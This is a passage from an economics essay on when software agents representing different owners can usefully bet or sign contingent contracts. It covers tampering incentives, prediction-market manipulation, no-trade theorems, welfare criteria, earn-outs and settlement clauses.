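In the last row, A would tamper if it bought even one claim, so it can only sell. A is in the same position as the sole owner in the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem.

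### A project that either agent can sabotage

Eliaz and Spiegler (2009), in *Bargaining over bets*, extended the result to two parties who can both influence the outcome. In their example, two team members each decide whether to work on a project that can be completed only if both work. They can verify whether the project was completed, but not who worked or whether it was worth doing.

Suppose the effort costs A and B $3,000 each. If the project is good, completing it brings A $11,000 and B $7,000, for net gains of $8,000 and $4,000. If it is bad, completing it brings nothing, so neither works. A thinks the project is 90% likely to be good and B thinks it is 50% likely, so A buys claims from B that pay out if the project is completed. If the project is good, B can still win the bet by not working. The table shows what B gets in that case at a price of 0.70.

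| Claims sold by B | B's result if it works | B's result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,000 | $0 |
| 2,000 | $3,400 | $1,400 |
| 4,000 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| 5,000 | $2,500 | $3,500 |

The largest bet that doesn't make B want to sabotage the project is 4,000 claims. With this bet, B pays A $1,200 if the project is completed, and A pays B $2,800 otherwise. B is then indifferent between completion and failure, so a real contract should use slightly fewer claims. The limit is the same at any price, because each claim B sells makes completion $1 worse for B relative to failure. If B were the more confident agent, A would be the potential saboteur, and the limit would be 8,000 claims because A has $8,000 to lose if the project fails.

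A therefore owns two thirds of a partnership of 12,000 claims. With uniform values, the simple auction works only for shares up to 57.7%, but Cramton and colleagues give a more general bidding game that works here. For these numbers, it amounts to this rule: B pays A $1,000 at the start, each agent then pays the other $6,000 times the square of its own reported credence, and the agent with the higher report buys claims up to the limit.

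A pays $4,860 and receives $2,500, so it gets 4,000 claims for $2,360, or 0.59 each. A's subjective gain is $1,240 and B's is $360. If A reports *r*, the part of its expected gain that depends on *r* is

0.9 × 12,000*r* − 6,000*r*²,

which is largest when *r* is 0.9.

Individual results can look very bad. If B's credence were 0.8, it would have to sell the same 4,000 claims for a total of $20, though it would value them at $3,200. Before the reports were opened, it would have expected to gain $1,640. Owners might struggle to accept such a rule even if their agents could commit to it.

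### What the results assume

Both agents must know the distribution that credences are drawn from. The payment of $6,000 times the square of the report works only for a uniform distribution. If A knew that B almost always holds 0.5, A would report 0.51 and save about $3,300. When tampering costs are equal, the auction's rules no longer depend on the distribution, but the agents still need to know it to choose their bids. Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that people might learn the distribution from a public poll. Software agents may know too much about each other for this to work. If B runs on a widely available model, A can ask that model the same question and get a good idea of what B will report.

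The agents must also care only about expected money. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that the Myerson-Satterthwaite result depends on this kind of assumption, and that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough.

Finally, A must not change its mind on learning B's credence. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that this can't hold if the agents started from a common prior and then saw different evidence. If A can learn something about the event from B's credence, equal tampering costs may not be enough. In *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, Moldovanu surveys partnerships of this kind and finds that differences in what the partners know become a major obstacle, whereas the main obstacle with private values is unequal ownership.

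The results are also less complete for events with more than two possible states, where the agents in effect co-own several assets. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) analyses two agents negotiating over two assets.

### Bets on prices

Agents that trade in a market can also influence its prices. Eliaz and Spiegler consider two sellers who bet on the market price. Both have the same production cost, which may turn out high or low. If it is high, either seller can win a bet on a low price by selling at a loss, so the gap between the two possible costs limits the size of the bet. Since both sellers would lose the same amount by tampering with the price, efficient betting is possible with any distribution.

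Whether an agent can profit by manipulating a bet also depends on the bet's form. *Optimal speculative trade among large traders* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2008) describes a buyer and a seller who bet on whether they will trade. The buyer can force a trade by offering its full value for the good, which costs it nothing compared with not trading, so any such bet is open to manipulation. A contract that pays the buyer the difference between the market price and the seller's cost avoids this problem. If the buyer pushes up the price by a dollar, it gains a dollar on the contract but pays a dollar more for the good, so it makes no profit by doing so.

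All-or-nothing bets on prices have attracted what looks like tampering on a large scale. In February 2026, the prediction market Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price rises over a five-minute window. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. In the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, when that trading ran against a side the market had given a 90% to 100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and broke even in the others. Dai and colleagues identified the accounts by their profits, so some may have been lucky, but luck wouldn't explain why prices partly reversed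 within seconds.

### Bets on an agent's own work, or on someone else's

Suppose a user pays an agent $500 for completing a task, and the two also bet on whether it will succeed. If the agent is more confident than the user, it buys claims on its own success, which works like a money-back guarantee. As long as the user can check the work, the agent can't fake success, so only its ceiling limits the bet. If the user is more confident, the agent sells claims on its own success, and once it has sold more than 500, it gains more by failing on purpose. If the agent's ceiling lets it buy 9,500 claims, it owns 5% of the partnership, which is far too little for efficient betting with uniform credences.

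Two agents can avoid this problem by betting on what a third agent does. Eliaz and Spiegler note that the stakes may then have no limit, because neither bettor can change the outcome alone. But bettors with large stakes can afford to bribe the third agent. In November 2025, a US indictment accused two baseball pitchers of rigging pitches for gamblers. The bettors allegedly won more than $450,000, and some of the alleged bribes were as small as $5,000, Front Office Sports reported.

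In March 2026, staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned that contracts settled by the action of one person or a small group may carry a heightened risk of manipulation, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* that by September, staff were treating bets on whether someone will say a particular word or attend an event as manipulable unless the exchange shows otherwise.

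### Logs, outside settlement and caps

The work of software agents can be logged in detail, which would allow larger bets. Suppose A and B have trustworthy logs of who worked on their joint project, but no proof of whether the project was good. If A worked and B didn't, B may have sabotaged a good project, or A may have worked on a bad one to make B look guilty. A's payment in that case can't be more than $4,000 below its payment on completion, or B will sabotage. It also can't be more than $3,000 above A's payment when neither works, or A will spend $3,000 on pointless effort. The limit on their bet therefore rises from 4,000 claims to 7,000. Logs that showed whether the project was good would remove the limit, because the agents could bet on that directly. In either case, someone other than the agents has to keep the logs.

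Having a third party settle the bet stops the agents from misreporting the result, but not from changing it. They can also tamper with the third party's instruments. In April 2026, Polymarket users won bets on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris, measured by a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that France's weather service filed a complaint about tampering.

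A better settlement formula can make tampering more expensive. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling its five-minute contract on an average price. The average soon covered the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. Dai and colleagues found that late pushes then stopped overturning results. The 921 accounts they had flagged in the 79 days before the change made $7.4 million in that period and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, since the researchers had selected accounts that were winning. A delivery contract could similarly depend on the average delay over twenty shipments, so that flying in one of them would barely change the average.

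Capping the stakes is the most direct remedy. After the pitching indictment, sportsbooks covering more than 98% of the US market agreed to limit bets on single pitches to $200, according to Fox Sports' *MLB, sportsbooks cap bets on individual pitches in response to pitch-rigging scandal*. In a forecasting market, caps can also keep out the traders who make prices accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850, had less accurate prices in the 2024 US election than exchanges without caps. One election is weak evidence, though, and price accuracy matters less to two agents that only want to bet with each other.

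For them, a cap that is the same in both directions has another advantage. If flying the parts in costs $1,000 and holding them back costs $9,000, no honest rule is fully efficient with uniform credences. But if the agents agree to trade at most 1,000 claims whichever of them buys, their shares become equal, and the simple auction collects everything available under the cap, which is $400 for A and B. The cap has to cover all the claims an agent holds on the event, because a supplier with 1,000 claims against each of ten buyers has as much reason to fly the parts in as one with 10,000 claims against a single buyer.

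## Whether a trade founded on disagreement benefits both sides

Every rule so far assumes that A keeps its credence of 0.9 after hearing that B's is 0.5. If B is a competent forecaster that has seen different evidence, A should probably change its mind, and the gain they were dividing may disappear. Even if neither changes its mind, economists dispute whether a trade that exists only because of the disagreement benefits both sides.

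### How an offer to bet can defeat itself

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people who start with the same probabilities can't have common knowledge that they now hold different credences in an event. Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

The agents' common knowledge leaves open a set of situations, which A's private information divides into cases. If it is common knowledge that A's credence in the event is 0.9, then it must be 0.9 in every case, so the event's probability across the whole set is also 0.9. If B's credence of 0.5 is common knowledge too, the same reasoning gives a probability of 0.5. Two agents with the same starting probabilities can't get both numbers for the same set, so their two credences can't both be common knowledge.

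Suppose A and B both know that three quarters of a carrier's shipments arrive on time, so each starts with a credence of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, that a given shipment will be on time. A then gets a report from the factory, and B gets an independent one from the port. A good report is three times as likely if the shipment will be on time, and a bad one is three times as likely if it will be late. A's report is good, so A's odds rise to 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. B's report is bad, so B's odds fall to 1 to 1, a credence of 0.5.

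A offers to buy claims at 0.70. If the factory report had been bad, A's credence would be 0.5 and A wouldn't make this offer, so B infers that the report was good. B triples its odds to 3 to 1, which is a credence of 0.75, and refuses to sell at 0.70.

If A offers 0.80 instead, B will want to sell. If the port report had been good, B would be at 27 to 1, a credence of 0.96, and would refuse. A can therefore infer that B will accept only if the report was bad, in which case the claims are worth 0.75 and A is overpaying. B refuses any price below 0.75, and A would regret offering any higher price that B accepted, so they don't bet.

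*Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models this kind of conversation for contingent agreements in general. If the two parties share a prior and it is common knowledge what each might have learned, discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem of 1982 extends the idea to markets. According to the theorem, if traders have already made every exchange that suits them and then receive private news, the news can't lead to a trade that everyone commonly knows to be acceptable. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) notes that the theorem assumes the traders are risk-averse and have "concordant" beliefs. Traders with concordant beliefs agree on how likely each piece of news would be if an event were going to happen and if it weren't, though they may disagree about how likely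 the event is.

The same thing happens with public news if A and B are equally rich Kelly bettors who have already traded at 0.70. At that price, neither wants to trade further. If they then hear of a port strike and agree on how strong that evidence is, as in the earlier example, the price at which neither wants to trade falls to 0.44, so the price changes but nobody trades.

Software could commit the agents to a rule in advance, which would stop them from reacting to each other's offers but wouldn't create a gain. Under Even Odds with a ceiling of 1, A and B would trade 0.8 claims at 0.70. Given both reports, A would gain 0.04 on average and B would lose 0.04. If A had the bad report and B the good one, A would lose instead. An agent that has already seen a bad report expects to lose 0.02 by taking part. Both would therefore join only if they committed before looking at their reports, and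 each would then expect to gain nothing.

### When disagreement survives

Agents with different priors can keep disagreeing however much they talk. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, take the huge volume of trade in financial markets as evidence that people's beliefs do differ in this way. But Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, shows that if such agents also have private signals that vary smoothly, each will refuse to bet either way over a middle range of odds.

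Different priors don't make a bet worthwhile for both sides if one side is known to have the answer. If everyone knows that the supplier's agent can see whether the parts have arrived, nobody should bet with it on their arrival. Galanis raises this problem for "oracles", services that report real-world events to programs on a blockchain. Users are anonymous, so an oracle could bet on something it is about to report.

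Disagreement can also survive because an agent reasons badly. An example in Geanakoplos (2021), *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, can be restated with an agent A that receives inspection results for a factory and a port but ignores bad ones. There is a 3/7 chance that both are fine, a 2/7 chance that only the factory is, and a 2/7 chance that only the port is. A can bet that both are fine, winning 1 if they are and losing 1 otherwise. When only the factory is fine, A ignores the bad news about the port and gives a 60% chance that both are fine, so it bets. It makes the same mistake when only the port is fine. Since it also bets when both are fine, A always bets, and it loses an average of 1/7 even to an opponent that has seen no results.

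Some of these errors don't lead to bets. Geanakoplos proves that agents with a common prior won't speculate if they never rule out the truth, would know the same things in any other case where those things are true, and always remember facts in the same order. A doesn't meet the last condition, because it remembers only the factory's result in one case and only the port's in another.

Agents may also keep disagreeing because they distrust each other. Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, shows that even slight doubts about other traders' rationality can allow large trades. In Neeman's illustration, a sensible trader might be late for work, leaving a junior colleague to buy something that should be sold. It is enough for some traders to suspect that others suspect this, even if nobody is late.

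A's reason to distrust B's report depends partly on the rule. If the price is the midpoint of the reports, B's report may be a bargaining position, and A can reasonably discount it. Under Even Odds, B does best to report honestly, so A has more reason to take B's report of 0.5 seriously. A rule that makes reports trustworthy may therefore remove the disagreement that the trade depends on.

### Copies of one model

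If A and B are copies of one AI model working for different owners, they should have nearly the same priors. The gap between 0.9 and 0.5 then comes mostly from what each has seen, such as its owner's files and search results. This is close to Aumann's setting, so each copy should treat the other's credence as evidence. In a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson write that someone's opinion "provides a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

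The copies can't combine their evidence from the two numbers alone, because the result also depends on the credence they started from. They can find out what credence the model would have given without either file, or they can exchange the files, if the owners allow it.

Some of the gap between two copies' estimates may come from randomness or instructions rather than from evidence or priors. A model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, and an instruction to sound confident could raise one copy's estimate. Averaging several answers or removing the instruction would improve the forecast, while betting would only move money between the owners. Two copies that agree may still both be wrong, since they are likely to share blind spots.

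### One bet, two probabilities

Suppose A and B have different priors and still disagree even though they trust each other's reports. Each agent expects to profit from the trade, given its own credence, but one agent's gain is the other's loss, so no single probability gives both an expected profit. Gilboa and colleagues report that the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

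Gilboa and colleagues compare two trades that are mathematically identical. In the first, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the second, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and they each bet a dollar. Nobody has a reason to change Alice's preference, because tastes can't be mistaken, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil.

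A third trade shows why a rule allowing only trades between people who agree would be too strict. Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose its $1 million investment if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but can't face the risk. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 0.3 but will put up the money for half of the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because Barry comes out ahead on average at any probability above one in six and Agnes risks nothing.

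The no-betting Pareto criterion separates these cases. Under it, a trade is an improvement only if everyone prefers it by their own beliefs and there is a single belief under which they would all prefer it. Nobody has to hold that belief. The start-up passes, but the test rules out the oil bet and any other pure bet between people who weren't exposed to the risk beforehand. A regulator can apply the test without knowing what the parties believe, as long as it knows their payoffs and attitudes to risk.

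Gilboa and colleagues also prove that when two parties accept a trade that fails the test, a bookmaker could use the same disagreement to make a guaranteed profit from them. A would still buy at 0.71 and B would still sell at 0.69, so a program that had watched them trade at 0.70 could buy from B, sell to A, and keep two cents per claim.

A weakness of the test is that it allows any shared belief. A trade passes if it would make everyone extremely happy in some outcome that both sides consider impossible, because a belief that gives that outcome enough probability would justify the trade. Gilboa and colleagues accept this, and ask for care in listing the possible outcomes. They don't want to limit the test to beliefs that lie between the parties' own, because at least one party must be wrong and both might be. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies how a policymaker who worries that both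 may be wrong should choose a belief.

### Judging a bet by every belief in between

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) takes a firmer position, which it introduces with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Joe was 90% sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Bob was 90% sure that it didn't. They bet $100, but had to cut the pillow open to settle it, and the winner had to pay $50 to replace the pillow. Each expected to make $35, even though together they were certain to lose $50.

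Under the belief-neutral criterion, an observer judges the bet using one probability for both people, and repeats this for every weighted average of their beliefs. The bet is inferior if it lowers total welfare every time, as it does here. In a version that doesn't add up welfare, the observer looks for an alternative that would leave both people better off. Judged by Joe's belief, for instance, both would be better off if Bob gave Joe $80 and they kept the pillow.

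A and B don't have to destroy anything to settle their bet. If they care only about expected money and trade without fees, the bet leaves their combined expected money unchanged at every probability, so the criterion doesn't rule out the bet. If they dislike risk, the bet makes them worse off in total. The table shows the bet A and B would make if they were Kelly bettors with a wealth of 1 each.

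| Probability used | A's expected log growth | B's expected log growth |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | 0.116 | 0.087 |
| 0.9 for both | 0.116 | −0.252 |
| 0.7 for both | −0.154 | −0.082 |
| 0.5 for both | −0.424 | 0.087 |

A benefits only if the probability is above 0.81, and B benefits only if it is below 0.60. If it is between those values, both would have done better not to bet.

The harm is much smaller when the stakes are small. For a supplier and a buyer who each have $1 million and value wealth logarithmically, the risk added by the delivery clause is equivalent to a loss of about $10 each at a probability of 0.7. Fees and the cost of running the agents could easily exceed that.

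The two criteria also support different conclusions about a bad bet. Under the no-betting criterion, the bet doesn't count as an improvement, but we can't conclude that A and B would be better off without it, because neither of them thinks so. Brunnermeier and colleagues set the agents' own beliefs aside, so they can conclude that the bet is worse than not betting.

### Three replies in defence of betting

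One reply is that people are entitled to act on their own beliefs. On a strict reading of the statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory, probabilities only describe a person's choices, so an outsider has no more right to correct them than to correct a taste for apples. Gilboa and colleagues call this view coherent but point out that people treat probabilities differently from tastes. They ask experts for probabilities and tell each other that a bet's odds are unreasonable.

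Brunnermeier and colleagues concede that their criterion is paternalistic. They mean it for cases where an observer has evidence that some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and they mostly set aside disagreements that come from different priors. They also allow that Joe and Bob may have enjoyed the bet enough to justify destroying the pillow, which an observer could find out by asking them.

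Bets can also pay people to find things out. Suppose Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to the public. Cutting it open is now worthwhile on average under Bob's belief but not under Joe's, so the criterion is inconclusive. In another of the paper's models, one trader can pay to learn whether both face a risk that they could insure each other against. Trading reveals the answer to the other trader for free, so when the two agree about the odds, the buyer receives only half of the information's value and may not buy it. Disagreement makes the trader more willing to pay by adding a chance to profit from speculation. But more disagreement also makes the information less valuable to the pair, because they use it to take bigger gambles.

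The best defence of the delivery clause is that it hedges the buyer's risk. Suppose the buyer has $20,000, values wealth logarithmically and would lose $10,000 if the parts came late. The $10,000 penalty removes that risk entirely. If the supplier cares only about expected money, both firms gain from the clause at any probability of punctual delivery between 0.70 and 0.77. The clause therefore passes the no-betting test, even though neither agent's credence is in that range. Doubling the penalty and the surcharge would add a pure bet to the insurance, and the added part would fail the test. For traders who are both risk-averse, Brunnermeier and colleagues find that trade is better than no trade when the risks to be shared are large and the disagreement is small.

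### The owner who keeps losing

Agents usually bet with someone else's money. Suppose A and B use Even Odds, with a ceiling of $1,000, to bet on whether each of a long series of similar shipments will arrive on time. A always reports a probability of 0.9, B always reports 0.5, and half of the shipments arrive on time. Each agent expects to gain $160 per bet. But A's owner loses an average of $160 per bet, or about $160,000 over a thousand bets, to B's owner, because Even Odds is designed to pay the better forecaster.

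Equal subjective gain is a poor measure of fairness to A's owner, because it counts A's mistake as a benefit. If A were more overconfident and reported 0.99, its subjective gain would rise to $240 per bet, and so would its owner's average loss.

Neither welfare criterion addresses this problem directly. The bets don't count as an improvement under the no-betting criterion, but that would also be true if A and B were equally skilled. If the owners care only about expected money, the losses count as a harmless transfer under the belief-neutral criterion, which doesn't specify who should pay whom.

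The right to act on one's own beliefs is also a weaker defence here, because A's owner may never have thought that 90% of the shipments would arrive on time. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for restricting bets especially strong when institutions manage other people's money. They would be troubled by a pension fund that offered its members half the market's return and justified this by saying it had adopted a more optimistic belief on their behalf. An owner who reads A's forecasts, sees its record and still wants to bet is in a position much closer to Ann's or Bill's.

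A's losses give its owner a good reason to fix or replace it, if the owner finds out about them. In a public market, other people would also benefit from the more accurate prices that better forecasters produce. A private series of bets may benefit nobody else, and A's owner could learn the same lesson by scoring A's forecasts without staking money.

Owners may also be too optimistic about their agents. Each may expect to be among the winners even though all agree that gains and losses from the bets sum to zero before fees. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe motorists who know the average accident rate but think that accidents happen to other people, so none of them wears a seat belt. The average rate is enough to establish that a seat-belt law would help them as a group if the harm belts prevent on average outweighs their inconvenience. Similarly, if a hundred owners each pay a $1 fee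 per round of bets, they can agree that the group loses $100 a round even if they disagree about whose agent is best.

The problem should show up quickly in A's record. If five of the first ten shipments are late, A's owner is down $1,600. If A's credence of 0.9 were right and the shipments were independent, the chance of five or fewer arriving on time would be only about 1 in 600. A program could then pause the betting and show the owner the record. If the owner corrected A's forecasts to match it, A would report about 0.5 for such shipments, and the two agents would have no disagreement left to bet on.

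## Contracts and shared policies that pay according to events

Many firms sign contingent contracts that contain a bet on a shipment, though few would let their agents place that bet directly. Under such a contract, neither side has to persuade the other to change its forecast. Max Bazerman and James Gillespie argued for these contracts in a 1999 article that is assigned reading in the University at Buffalo's *Negotiating Uncertainty*. The benefits they listed include turning a difference of opinion into a reason to agree, exposing bluffing, spreading risk and giving people a motive to keep their promises.

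They also thought it would reduce the advantage of the better-informed side. It does if that side is bluffing, because the bluffer has to pay when the claim proves false, but if the better-informed side is right, the sceptic pays. Guhan Subramanian of Harvard makes this point in the Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, using the example of a homeowner who doubts a contractor's schedule, promises a bonus for finishing on time and overpays because the schedule was sound.

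### Delay penalties, price caps and earn-outs

In the same article, some homeowners offer a contractor a 5% bonus for finishing on time and charge a 5% penalty for finishing late. On a $100,000 job, this is a $5,000 bet at even odds. The bet alone favors the homeowners only if they think the contractor is more likely than not to be late. If they think there is a 70% chance that the contractor will finish on time, they expect to pay a net $2,000, which might still be worthwhile if the bonus makes the contractor work faster.

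The Program on Negotiation's *contingent contract*, a shorter guide, recommends a late-completion discount as a test of honesty, since a contractor who believes his estimate should accept it. But a contractor who is honestly 90% sure of finishing on time might refuse a $10,000 discount clause, because he would expect to lose $1,000 and get nothing in return. His refusal would be more revealing if the homeowner had offered to raise the price by $3,000, because he would then have to be less than 70% sure or unable to bear the risk.

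Price adjustments work similarly. A town might ask its fuel-oil vendor to cap annual price increases at 10%. Neither can affect the world oil price, so the cap can't improve anyone's effort. It shifts risk to the vendor, and if the vendor thinks a sharp rise is less likely than the town does, the cap is also a bet on the oil price.

Earn-outs are the largest contracts of this kind. The buyer of a company pays part of the price only if the company later reaches a target, such as a revenue level or regulatory approval. Suppose a startup will be worth $10 million to its founders if its product is approved and $2 million if not. A larger firm could make it worth $12 million with approval and $2 million without. The founders think approval is 90% likely, so they value the startup at $9.2 million. The larger firm thinks it is 50% likely and values the startup at $7 million. No fixed price suits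 both, even though the startup is worth at least as much to the larger firm whether or not the product is approved.

If the larger firm pays $2 million now and $9 million on approval, both sides come out $1 million ahead if the product is approved and break even if it isn't. The earn-out works because it removes the bet in a fixed-price sale, where the side that doubts the product would be buying the risk from the side that believes in it.

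*M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that earn-outs made up about a quarter of the total value in private-company purchases that used earn-outs or similar payments between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 the median share was 39% in deals below $10 million and about 20% in deals above $500 million.

People sometimes miss a contingent agreement that is available to them. In two experiments, Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005), in *It's a Bet!*, varied how much negotiators cared about their relationship and how accountable they were for the result. Negotiators were less likely to build a contingent agreement when one of these pressures was stronger than the other.

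### The delivery deal in full

Suppose the parts cost the supplier $90,000 to make and are worth $110,000 to the buyer if they arrive by 1 March, or $100,000 if they arrive later. A, the supplier's agent, still thinks the parts are 90% likely to arrive on time, while B, the buyer's agent, thinks the probability is 50%.

With a fixed price, a delay costs the supplier nothing, so A's credence doesn't matter. B values the shipment at $105,000 on average. Any price between $90,000 and $105,000 suits both sides, and their expected gains always sum to $15,000. At $97,500, each expects to gain $7,500.

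Now let them raise the price to $100,500 and add a $10,000 penalty for late delivery. The subjective gains are

A: 100,500 − 90,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = $9,500

B: 105,000 − 100,500 + 0.5 × 10,000 = $9,500.

Each agent gains $2,000 more than at the fixed price. This is the delivery clause from the first section. So far, the extra $4,000 comes entirely from the agents' disagreement.

A penalty can also change what the supplier does. As in the earlier section on tampering, suppose the parts will be late only if the port is blocked, and the supplier can then fly them in for $4,000. At a fixed price it wouldn't fly them in, but with the clause it would, to avoid the $10,000 penalty. A thinks the port is 10% likely to be blocked, so it expects flights to cost $400 on average, and the supplier's gain from the clause rises from $2,000 to $2,600. B still expects $2,000, since the buyer now gets the parts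 on time instead of compensation.

Finally, suppose the buyer values wealth logarithmically, as in the previous section. The fixed-price deal would leave it with $20,000 if the parts are on time and $10,000 if they are late, which at B's credence is as good as a certain $14,142. The clause guarantees the buyer $17,000, a gain of $2,858. The two firms' gains now sum to $5,458.

We can find how much of the gain comes from betting by recalculating it with the same probability for both agents. If both put the chance that the port stays open at 0.7, it is blocked 30% of the time. When it is blocked, each flight costs $4,000 and prevents $10,000 of harm, so the option to fly is worth $1,800 on average. Relieving the buyer of its risk is worth another $755. The remaining $2,903 exists only because the agents disagree.

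| Probability used for both | From better incentives | From sharing risk | Left over, from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $600 | $339 | $4,519 |
| 0.7 | $1,800 | $755 | $2,903 |
| 0.5 | $3,000 | $858 | $1,600 |

How much of the deal is a bet depends on the probability. An owner who doubts its agent's forecasts can still use the table, because the middle two columns show what would remain if the agents came to agree. In this example, both firms gain from the clause if they agree on any probability from 0.25 to 0.77.

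The supplier always flies the parts in when it has to, so it never pays the penalty. A penalty of $5,000 with the same surcharge would have the same effect.

### What a settlement clause has to fix

A settlement clause states how the parties will decide what happened. It has to define the event, name the source that decides the result, set a date, and specify what happens if the result is unclear.

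Johnson & Johnson's 2019 purchase of Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, shows how a contract can define an event too narrowly. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if the robots reached ten milestones. The contract tied the first milestone for one robot, iPlatform, to 510(k), a US approval route for devices similar to ones already on the market. The regulator then closed that route for iPlatform's first use and required a review meant for novel devices.

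A lower court treated approval by the new route as equivalent. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), reasoning that the parties could have foreseen the change and bargained over it. Delaware courts will fill a gap in a contract only if nobody could have anticipated the problem. *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) suggests defining a milestone to include alternative and successor routes.

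The Auris contract also gave the buyer, Johnson & Johnson, control of the robots and therefore of whether it would have to pay. The company pitted iPlatform against a robot of its own, merged the two projects and eventually shelved iPlatform. But the contract required a specified level of effort, and most of the award of more than $1 billion will stand because the company failed to provide it on later milestones. A Delaware judge said in 2009 that earn-outs convert "today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation", according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J’s Billion-Dollar Appeal Aims Spotlight at ‘Litigation Trap’*.

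Parties can disagree even about an accounting figure. The CLS Blue Sky Blog describes disputes over buyers that move expenses into the earn-out period or charge the acquired company for head-office overheads. Both practices lower the profit that the payment depends on.

OpenAI and Microsoft had trouble with both the event and the source. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the attempts to make that definition more precise. A 2023 agreement reportedly required systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This set a numerical threshold, but someone still had to judge whether a system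 could earn that much.

OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. Under a new agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-share agreement with Microsoft had no fixed end date and would last until the panel verified AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that these payments would instead run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

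Delivery is much easier to define than AGI. A and B could specify that at least 95% of the parts must pass the buyer's factory gate, undamaged, by midnight local time on 1 March. They could use the carrier's record to determine whether this happened, or a named inspector if there is no record by 15 March. A homeowner commenting on the Program on Negotiation's article described charging a builder $250 for each day of delay, with exact plans and an independent inspection to determine when the work was complete. A daily charge also leaves less money in dispute when the parts arrive an hour after midnight.

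If the inspector can't decide either, the parties can cancel the clause and refund the $3,000 surcharge, which gives the same result as settling the bet at its price of 0.70. However, a supplier whose parts are late would then save $7,000 by losing the records. If the supplier chose the carrier, it would be safer to count missing records as a late delivery.

### A machine with two owners

A contract can list a few events in advance, but two parties that jointly own a machine may want it to act for both of them for years, in situations that neither can list. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such a machine must do for its policy to be Pareto optimal when its owners have different beliefs. A policy is a complete plan for what the machine will do after anything it might observe. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, gave the result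 in a slightly different form.

Call the owners A and B. After the machine has made observations *o*, a Pareto optimal policy chooses the action *x* that maximises

*w*<sub>A</sub> P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) E<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub> | *o*, *x*] + *w*<sub>B</sub> P<sub>B</sub>(*o*) E<sub>B</sub>[*U*<sub>B</sub> | *o*, *x*].

The starting weights, *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub>, are fixed before the machine is switched on. P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability of those observations under A's original beliefs, given the machine's past actions. E<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub> | *o*, *x*] is how well A expects the action to serve A's interests. The machine therefore uses each owner's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that owner's interests, and gives more priority to whichever owner predicted its observations better.

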